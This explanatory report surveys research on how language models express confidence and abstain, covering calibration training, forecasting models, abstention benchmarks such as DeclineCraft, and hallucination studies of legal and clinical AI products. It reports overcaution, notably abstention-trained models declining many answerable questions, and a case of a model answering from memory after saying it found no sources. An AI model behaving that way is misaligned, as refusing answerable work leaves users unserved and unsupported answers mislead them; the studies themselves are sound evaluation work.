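Training on rating improved discrimination in all three fields. Calibration improved in medicine and law, and on average across the three, but got worse on TruthfulQA. The same happened with Llama-3.1-70B, whose ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 in medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 in law but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

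The difficulty of the training questions may explain the exception. The researchers had removed many questions on which the model always gave the same answer, so GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% to 49% of the remaining test questions right before training. On TruthfulQA, it got 81% right and was already fairly well calibrated. A model that has learned how confident to be on hard questions may be too doubtful on easier ones.

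Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers used the raw level of agreement among the model's answers as the target, without checking it against the right answers, discrimination was about the same but ECE on the exam questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05. Agreement was enough to teach the model which answers were more likely to be right, but learning how likely required its accuracy on the training questions, and that accuracy may differ in a new field.

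### Confidence training on one field

The same study trained GPT-4.1-mini to rate its answers on one set of questions at a time. The table shows the resulting ECE on each set.

| Trained on | Exam questions | School maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Exam questions | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| School maths | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Trivia | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

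Training on any one set reduced ECE on the other two, and the same was true of Llama-3.1-70B. Narrow training therefore doesn't always worsen calibration elsewhere. However, both models were very overconfident on all three sets, so simply lowering their confidence would have helped on all of them.

Discrimination is a stricter test because lowering every confidence score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose by an average of 0.16 on the dataset it was trained on but only 0.05 on other datasets, and it fell on trivia after training on maths.

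Trivia training carried over least well. It used only 800 examples, while each of the other sets had 2,000, so the reason may be the smaller number of examples rather than the subject matter. Training on trivia also cut the model's accuracy on school maths from 21% to 6%. The exam questions cover 14 subjects, including maths, so training on them was not very narrow.

The last row does not show transfer, because the three training sets included the one being tested. For medicine and law, the study tabulates results only for models trained on all three sets, so it doesn't show how much the additional fields helped there.

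### Rating one answer and comparing two

Learning to compare questions made GPT-4.1-mini better at comparing medical questions, but not at rating its confidence in single answers. When the model got one of two medical questions right and the other wrong, it picked the one it got right as the safer choice 80% of the time, up from 66%. Its confidence ratings on medical questions became slightly worse.

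Learning to rate answers did not reliably improve the model's ability to compare them either. The researchers conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate skills, even though both could use the same internal representation of its own knowledge.

Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in medicine and law, but it may also have involved more examples. Llama-3.1-70B, however, was worse at comparing questions in new fields after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone. A hospital that trains a model to state percentages would therefore still need to test whether the model can choose which of two cases to send to a doctor.

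### Training only on forecasts

Forecasting gives a model practice with uncertainty, because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions to produce OpenForecaster-8B. Other language models wrote about 52,000 of the questions from news articles, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Another 2,000 were yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

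The training used reinforcement learning with the calibration reward from RLCR, plus an extra point for each right answer. The extra point matters most on hard questions. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, and it reports 10% confidence. Under the calibration reward alone, the guess scores an average of 0.1² = 0.01, barely above the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. With the extra point, the average rises to 0.11.

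Under the calibration reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the additional point, that share fell to about 4%, accuracy improved, and the combined score for accuracy and calibration did not get worse. A reward for honest confidence can therefore produce many abstentions or very few, depending on how much it rewards doubtful guesses.

Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions). Calibration improved on all three, although the model had been trained only on forecasts. To make the model abstain when it is unsure, they suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

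Forecasting is a narrow task, but the news covers many subjects, including politics, sport, crime and entertainment. OpenForecaster is therefore evidence that confidence can carry over from one kind of question to another, but weaker evidence that practice in a single subject would have the same effect.

Transfer between question formats was poor even within forecasting. Chandak and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 open questions. They scored open forecasts on a scale where higher is better and an answer with zero confidence scores 0. The starting model scored −0.009, the yes-or-no version scored 0.004, and the open-question version scored 0.086. Training only on open questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. The two training sets came from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

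Such training can leave a model overconfident even in the field it was trained on, as another forecasting model shows. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, also made from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Its forecasts at about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for estimates from a probe trained on its internal activity.

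The probe and the stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's advantage was therefore in setting the level of confidence, not in identifying wrong forecasts. That advantage carried over imperfectly to questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera, which the training had not used. The probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on these questions, though stated confidence was worse, at 0.178.

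### A calibrator on new forecasting questions

Developers can also leave the forecasting model unchanged and train a second model to correct its forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, used a one-billion-parameter model that takes a yes-or-no question and the first model's forecast and produces a range of probabilities. The average of that range becomes the new forecast. They trained the second model on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts.

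The table shows results on 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. Future-as-a-label-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B trained on forecasts. For these questions, the measures compare the stated probability of "yes" with what happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.116 | 0.609 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibrator | 0.235 | 0.061 | 0.620 |
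| Qwen3-32B | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.658 |

With the calibrator, the general models had better Brier scores and calibration than the forecasting models made from them, although OpenForecaster had slightly better discrimination than Qwen3-8B with the calibrator. Future-as-a-label-32B did worse than its starting model on every measure, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got from always answering 50%.

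By contrast, the training behind Future-as-a-label-32B lowered expected calibration error from 0.111 to 0.046 on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Calibration training can therefore fail to carry over to a different source of questions, even when the task is the same.

Platt scaling, a simpler correction, had the same problem. When Dai and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3-8B's forecasts on the first two sites, it raised the model's ECE on Kalshi from 0.116 to 0.146. It applies the same curve to every forecast, whereas the calibrator also reads the question and can adjust its correction accordingly. The calibrator also had an advantage over the forecasting models, because it trained entirely on questions from forecasting sites, while they trained mostly or entirely on questions written from news articles.

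### Learning to say "I am unsure"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained models to say whether they were sure of an answer instead of giving a percentage. They asked a model every question in a training set and checked its answers. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

In one study, researchers trained models on half the subject areas in a question set and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model gets more answers right and when it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

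| Starting model | Factual questions: ordinary fine-tuning | Factual questions: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six cases, and the largest model gained by far the most. OpenLLaMA-3B's MMLU scores are close to random guessing among four options, so that case is weak evidence. The measure also rewards accuracy, so the gains do not reflect only better self-knowledge.

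Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of five question sets and tested them on a sixth. R-Tuning again beat ordinary fine-tuning, and they describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that training on several tasks can strengthen. But both methods used the same mixture, so the comparison is better evidence for adding expressions of certainty than for adding tasks.

### Abstaining more without choosing better

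The measure of success in *R-Tuning* did not show how many answerable questions a cautious model would decline. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search the game's documentation as it stood on 31 March 2025. That documentation answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about details documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armor provides.

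On those 300 questions, an answer is correct only if it states that the model lacks the information. One model answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would provide no protection. This counts as an error because the model had no basis for concluding that the item did not exist.

Three of the models tested were trained specifically to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its baseline, the general model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It therefore abstained on about 268 questions it could not have answered from the documentation and about 395 whose answers were in it. Some of those 395 abstentions may have been sensible, because the search failed to find the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

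Trust-Align abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions and 56.4% of answerable ones, a gap of about 33 percentage points. The general model's gap was at most 35.7 points, and was close to that if the model attempted nearly every answerable question, as most models in the test did. In that case, abstention training made the model far more cautious without making it better at choosing which questions to decline.

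Thakur and colleagues similarly conclude that the training moved all three models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining, but not beyond the best combinations that other models achieved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones with reasoning turned off. Gemini is probably much larger than Trust-Align, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training.

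Giving models relevant documents often improved both sides of the trade-off between abstaining and answering. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, a single search raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. In 33 of the 40, the model also attempted more of the answerable questions. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

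### Broad knowledge and broad practice with uncertainty

A model can know many subjects and still need training in how to express uncertainty about them. GPT-4.1-mini, a general model, was far too confident in school maths until it received training that corrected this without adding knowledge. In DeclineCraft, larger models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at abstaining when they lacked the answer.

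A developer can also keep a model's knowledge specialised while broadening its practice at expressing uncertainty. A medical model could learn new facts only about medicine but practise stating its confidence on questions about law, history and science. The results above suggest that this practice should also include both easy and hard questions and the answer formats users will need, such as percentages, comparisons and abstentions.

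None of these studies isolates the effect of broader practice, so its value is still uncertain. Isolating it would require giving some models confidence examples from one field and others the same number from several, then testing all the models on fields absent from the examples. Tests of abstention would also have to include answerable questions.

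## How should one choose between a specialised and a general system?

The choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. A system that often guesses may suit a student revising for an exam but not a nurse checking a dose.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average value is

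$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading tests, solved for the threshold instead of the penalty. At c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and at c = 9 it is 90%.

The rule assigns no penalty to abstention, but someone may then have to find the answer another way. If each abstention carries a penalty of d, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and d = 0.2, it is 40%.

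### An invented comparison

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and an unanswered question scores zero. A specialised system that answers all 100 questions in its field and gets 85 right scores 85 − 15c. A general system that answers 70 of them and gets 66 right scores 66 − 4c. The specialised system gives 19 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if c is below 19/11, or about 1.7.

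Suppose 10 of the 100 questions fall outside the field. The specialised system still answers them but gets only 3 right, while the general system performs as before. The specialised system is then better only if c is below about 0.8.

| System | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 66 | 4 | 64 | 62 | 58 | 46 |
| Specialised, all questions in its field | 85 | 15 | 77.5 | 70 | 55 | 10 |
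| Specialised, 10 questions outside its field | 79.5 | 20.5 | 69.3 | 59 | 38.5 | −23 |
| The same, but declining those 10 | 76.5 | 13.5 | 69.8 | 63 | 49.5 | 9 |
| Specialised, all in its field, declining its 20 least confident answers | 77 | 3 | 75.5 | 74 | 71 | 62 |

At c = 1, the general system does better when more than about 7% of the questions fall outside the field. A filter that detected and declined those questions would put the specialised system slightly ahead again, without retraining.

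The last row assumes that the specialised system's confidence scores identify its errors well, so that only 8 of its 20 least confident answers are right. If the user discards those 20, the specialised system beats the general one at every value of c. A system that answers everything can therefore be the better choice if it gives a useful confidence score.

The penalty for abstaining can also change the result. At c = 2, when every question is in the field, the general system leads 58 to 55. But it abstains 30 times, so it falls behind if the penalty is more than 0.1 points per abstention.

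### What "specialised" means in a product

Some specialised products are built from general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the components of Doctorina, a clinical product that uses OpenAI's o3 for the doctor's role, GPT-5 for final recommendations and attachments, and smaller OpenAI models for tasks such as translation and references. Research on fine-tuned models may be little help in judging how such a product handles uncertainty.

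Models fine-tuned on medicine have a mixed record. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical versions beat their starting models on most of the health datasets it tested. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on real clinical text and found that medical models as a group were no better than general ones. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came 14th. These results are compatible because a medical model can improve on its starting model and still trail a larger or newer general one. Neither result concerns calibration, which medical training has sometimes worsened and sometimes improved.

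### A general model with the field's documents

Retrieval gives a system another reason to abstain, since its search may find nothing relevant. In 2024, legal publishers were advertising retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of the publishers' products on just over 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper sources.

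The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. The final column gives the penalty per error at which a product would score zero, if incomplete answers neither raise nor lower the score.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Error cost for a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 3.8 |
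| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 1.2 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. It searched only articles by the publisher's lawyers, so its many incomplete answers were probably due more to missing documents than to good judgement about its limits.

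All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model that answered without the publishers' documents. However, GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged the model from expressing uncertainty. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much document search alone improves honesty.

General assistants have since gained web search. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal questions to three legal products and ChatGPT, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, but the legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT and one of the legal products each reported 8 times that they could not find the right documents, but ChatGPT then answered from memory anyway. Vendors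 could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer, so the results may overstate how well legal products perform in general.

Well-designed specialised search can do much better than the commercial tools. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. One was STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build. STARA preserves the structure of each legal code and adds to each provision the definitions and cross-references it depends on. A language model then judges whether the provision is relevant. STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw AI.

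Some of STARA's apparent errors were due to gaps in the answer key, which came from a survey by government lawyers. Correcting them raised its score from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the other tools' scores in the same way, so only the 83% is comparable with them. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters.

Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the state laws it should have. It lists the states where it finds a given law, so a user cannot tell whether a missing state has no such law or the search missed it. Omissions, as well as fabrications, can therefore hide a tool's uncertainty.

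The best search method can also depend on the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four general models with two search methods and tested them on European data-protection law and a French-language civil code. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. On data-protection questions, switching from keyword search to search by meaning raised GPT-5's rate from 20% to 36% but lowered GPT-4's from 31% to 20%.

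Long answers also have more room for error. With keyword search, GPT-5 made an average of 18 claims per answer on data protection. On average, about 1.5% of the claims in an answer were faulty, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one faulty claim. The exact rates need some caution, because several civil-code systems have more answers containing a contradicted claim than answers containing a contradicted or unsupported one, which should be impossible.

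### Clinical products compared with general models

Clinical comparisons of specialised and general systems have produced opposite results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. Another 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its loss rate. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

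*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from the hospital system NYU Langone in which three general models beat two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Part of the study used public test questions, which the general models may have seen in training, but another part used 100 real clinical questions, and doctors graded the answers. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, and the researchers stand by their results. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several centres, also rated a general system, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, above two specialised ones.

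The source of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Feng and colleagues note that their questions came from OpenEvidence users, while NYU Langone's came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users, so a hospital should test both kinds on questions from its staff.

The doctors in the OpenEvidence and NYU studies rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Their ratings don't show which system is better calibrated or more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer.

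### Narrow statistical predictors

Some tasks do not need a language model. A hospital that wants to know each patient's risk of readmission can fit a logistic regression to its own records. This predictor multiplies measurements such as age and blood test results by fitted weights, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Here the x's are the measurements and the b's are the fitted numbers. Standard fitting chooses b₀ so that

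$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$$

where y is 1 for a patient who returned and 0 for one who did not. The average predicted risk therefore equals the actual readmission rate in those records. A language model that states a risk of 20% comes with no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the average over past patients, so the predictor can still be wrong for particular groups or for later patients.

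The predictor is also easy to recalibrate. If another hospital has a higher readmission rate, the hospital can refit b₀ alone, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. With a factor of 2.25, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%, and 30% becomes 49%. This works if the overall rate is different but the measurements relate to risk in the same way.

A logistic regression has a fixed scope. It cannot invent a citation or attempt a legal question, but it can still give an unreliable answer for cases unlike those it was fitted to. For example, if a hospital fitted the model to adults, the model will calculate a risk for a child without warning.

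Small language models trained on clinical notes are an intermediate option. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that such models, with 345 million parameters, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were given only instructions and examples in the prompt. General models have improved greatly since then, and the result concerns task performance, not calibration. A hospital could choose between any of these systems and a logistic regression by having each predict outcomes for the same past patients and comparing their Brier scores.

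### Routing between models

A buyer can also combine systems. In the invented example, a router could send the 90 questions in the field to the specialised system and the other 10 to the general one. If the general system does as well on those 10 as on the rest, the combination gives about 83 right answers and 14 wrong ones. At c = 1 it scores 69, better than either system alone. At c = 2 it scores 55, against 58 for the general system, because the router doesn't reduce the specialised system's errors within its own field.

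Models can also check one another's answers. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to do this in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. In the first, several models comment on an answer and another model decides whether to accept it. In the second, other models argue for different answers, and the system abstains if the original model changes its answer in most cases. One of the two methods performed best in 9 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and they improved the accuracy of decisions about when to abstain by up to 19.3%. However, both methods require several model calls per question, and models that share a misconception may all approve the same wrong answer.

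A method that takes fewer resources is to train a separate selector that estimates each answer's chance of being right and withholds doubtful ones. Terven and colleagues tested one at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which suit cases where a wrong answer does about 1.9 and 5.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On trivia, a general model answered 31% of the questions with the selector and 20% with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. Of the answers given, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23% with the filter.

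When Terven and colleagues applied the selector to a different set of factual questions without recalibrating it, only 54% of the answers it released at the 65% threshold were right, and always abstaining would have scored better. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers worded differently, but correcting a sample of the grades did not turn the average loss into a gain. Buyers who add a selector or a router should recalibrate it on questions from their own setting.

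### The case for a specialised system

A specialised system may be the better choice even if a general one gives slightly better answers. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* notes that OpenEvidence complies with the US health privacy law HIPAA and that Prof. Valmed, the other specialised product in the study, is a certified medical device in Europe. Doctors can therefore use these products with patient data, which they often cannot do with a public chatbot.

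An organisation can run a small model on its own computers, which keeps confidential records in-house and may cost less when there are many questions. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes and read the model's token probabilities, both of which make recalibration easier. These advantages come from running the model locally, so a small general model with downloadable weights offers them too. However, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* warns that a model trained on patient notes can leak them if the hospital shares it.

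A system is easier to test when its scope is fixed. Measuring an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 questions, so testing a system in ten fields takes about 2,000 if each field is measured separately. A hospital that uses a general model only for cardiology needs only about 200, as long as it prevents people from using the model for anything else.

### What to test before buying

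The buyer should decide how heavily to penalise errors before seeing any test results, perhaps by asking the people who will use the answers how many right ones would make up for one wrong one. The test needs ordinary local questions with known answers, unanswerable questions from the field, and questions from outside the field.

For calibration, the answers just above the threshold matter most. At c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so at least 80% of the answers the system gives with 80% to 85% confidence should be right. If only 65% are, the buyer should raise the cut-off or recalibrate the scores.

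The unanswerable questions should include some with missing details and some with false premises. In one question used by Magesh and colleagues, a pedestrian faces a theft charge for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on someone's solar panels. The buyer should also count abstentions on answerable questions, because training a model to abstain can make it decline those too.

A perfect result on a short test is weak evidence. If a system handles n unanswerable questions without inventing an answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 questions without a failure, the rate could still be about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions without a failure.

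People who know the field should grade at least a sample of the answers. In the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when it acted as judge, although the doctors had ranked it last. Experts also disagree with each other, so two people should grade some of the same answers. When Magesh and colleagues had another person regrade 48 responses, the grades agreed 85% of the time.

The buyer should repeat the test and refit any confidence threshold after every update to the model, the documents, the search method or the prompt. If the system has no version number, the buyer may not notice an update, so it should also retest on a regular schedule. OpenEvidence, for example, gave no version number for the system that Feng, Patel and colleagues tested, so they could identify it only by date. Between tests, the buyer should track how many questions fall outside the field, since a small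 rise can change which system is better.

Published studies are a poor substitute for this monitoring. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine tested a model in real clinical work and only nine described monitoring after deployment.
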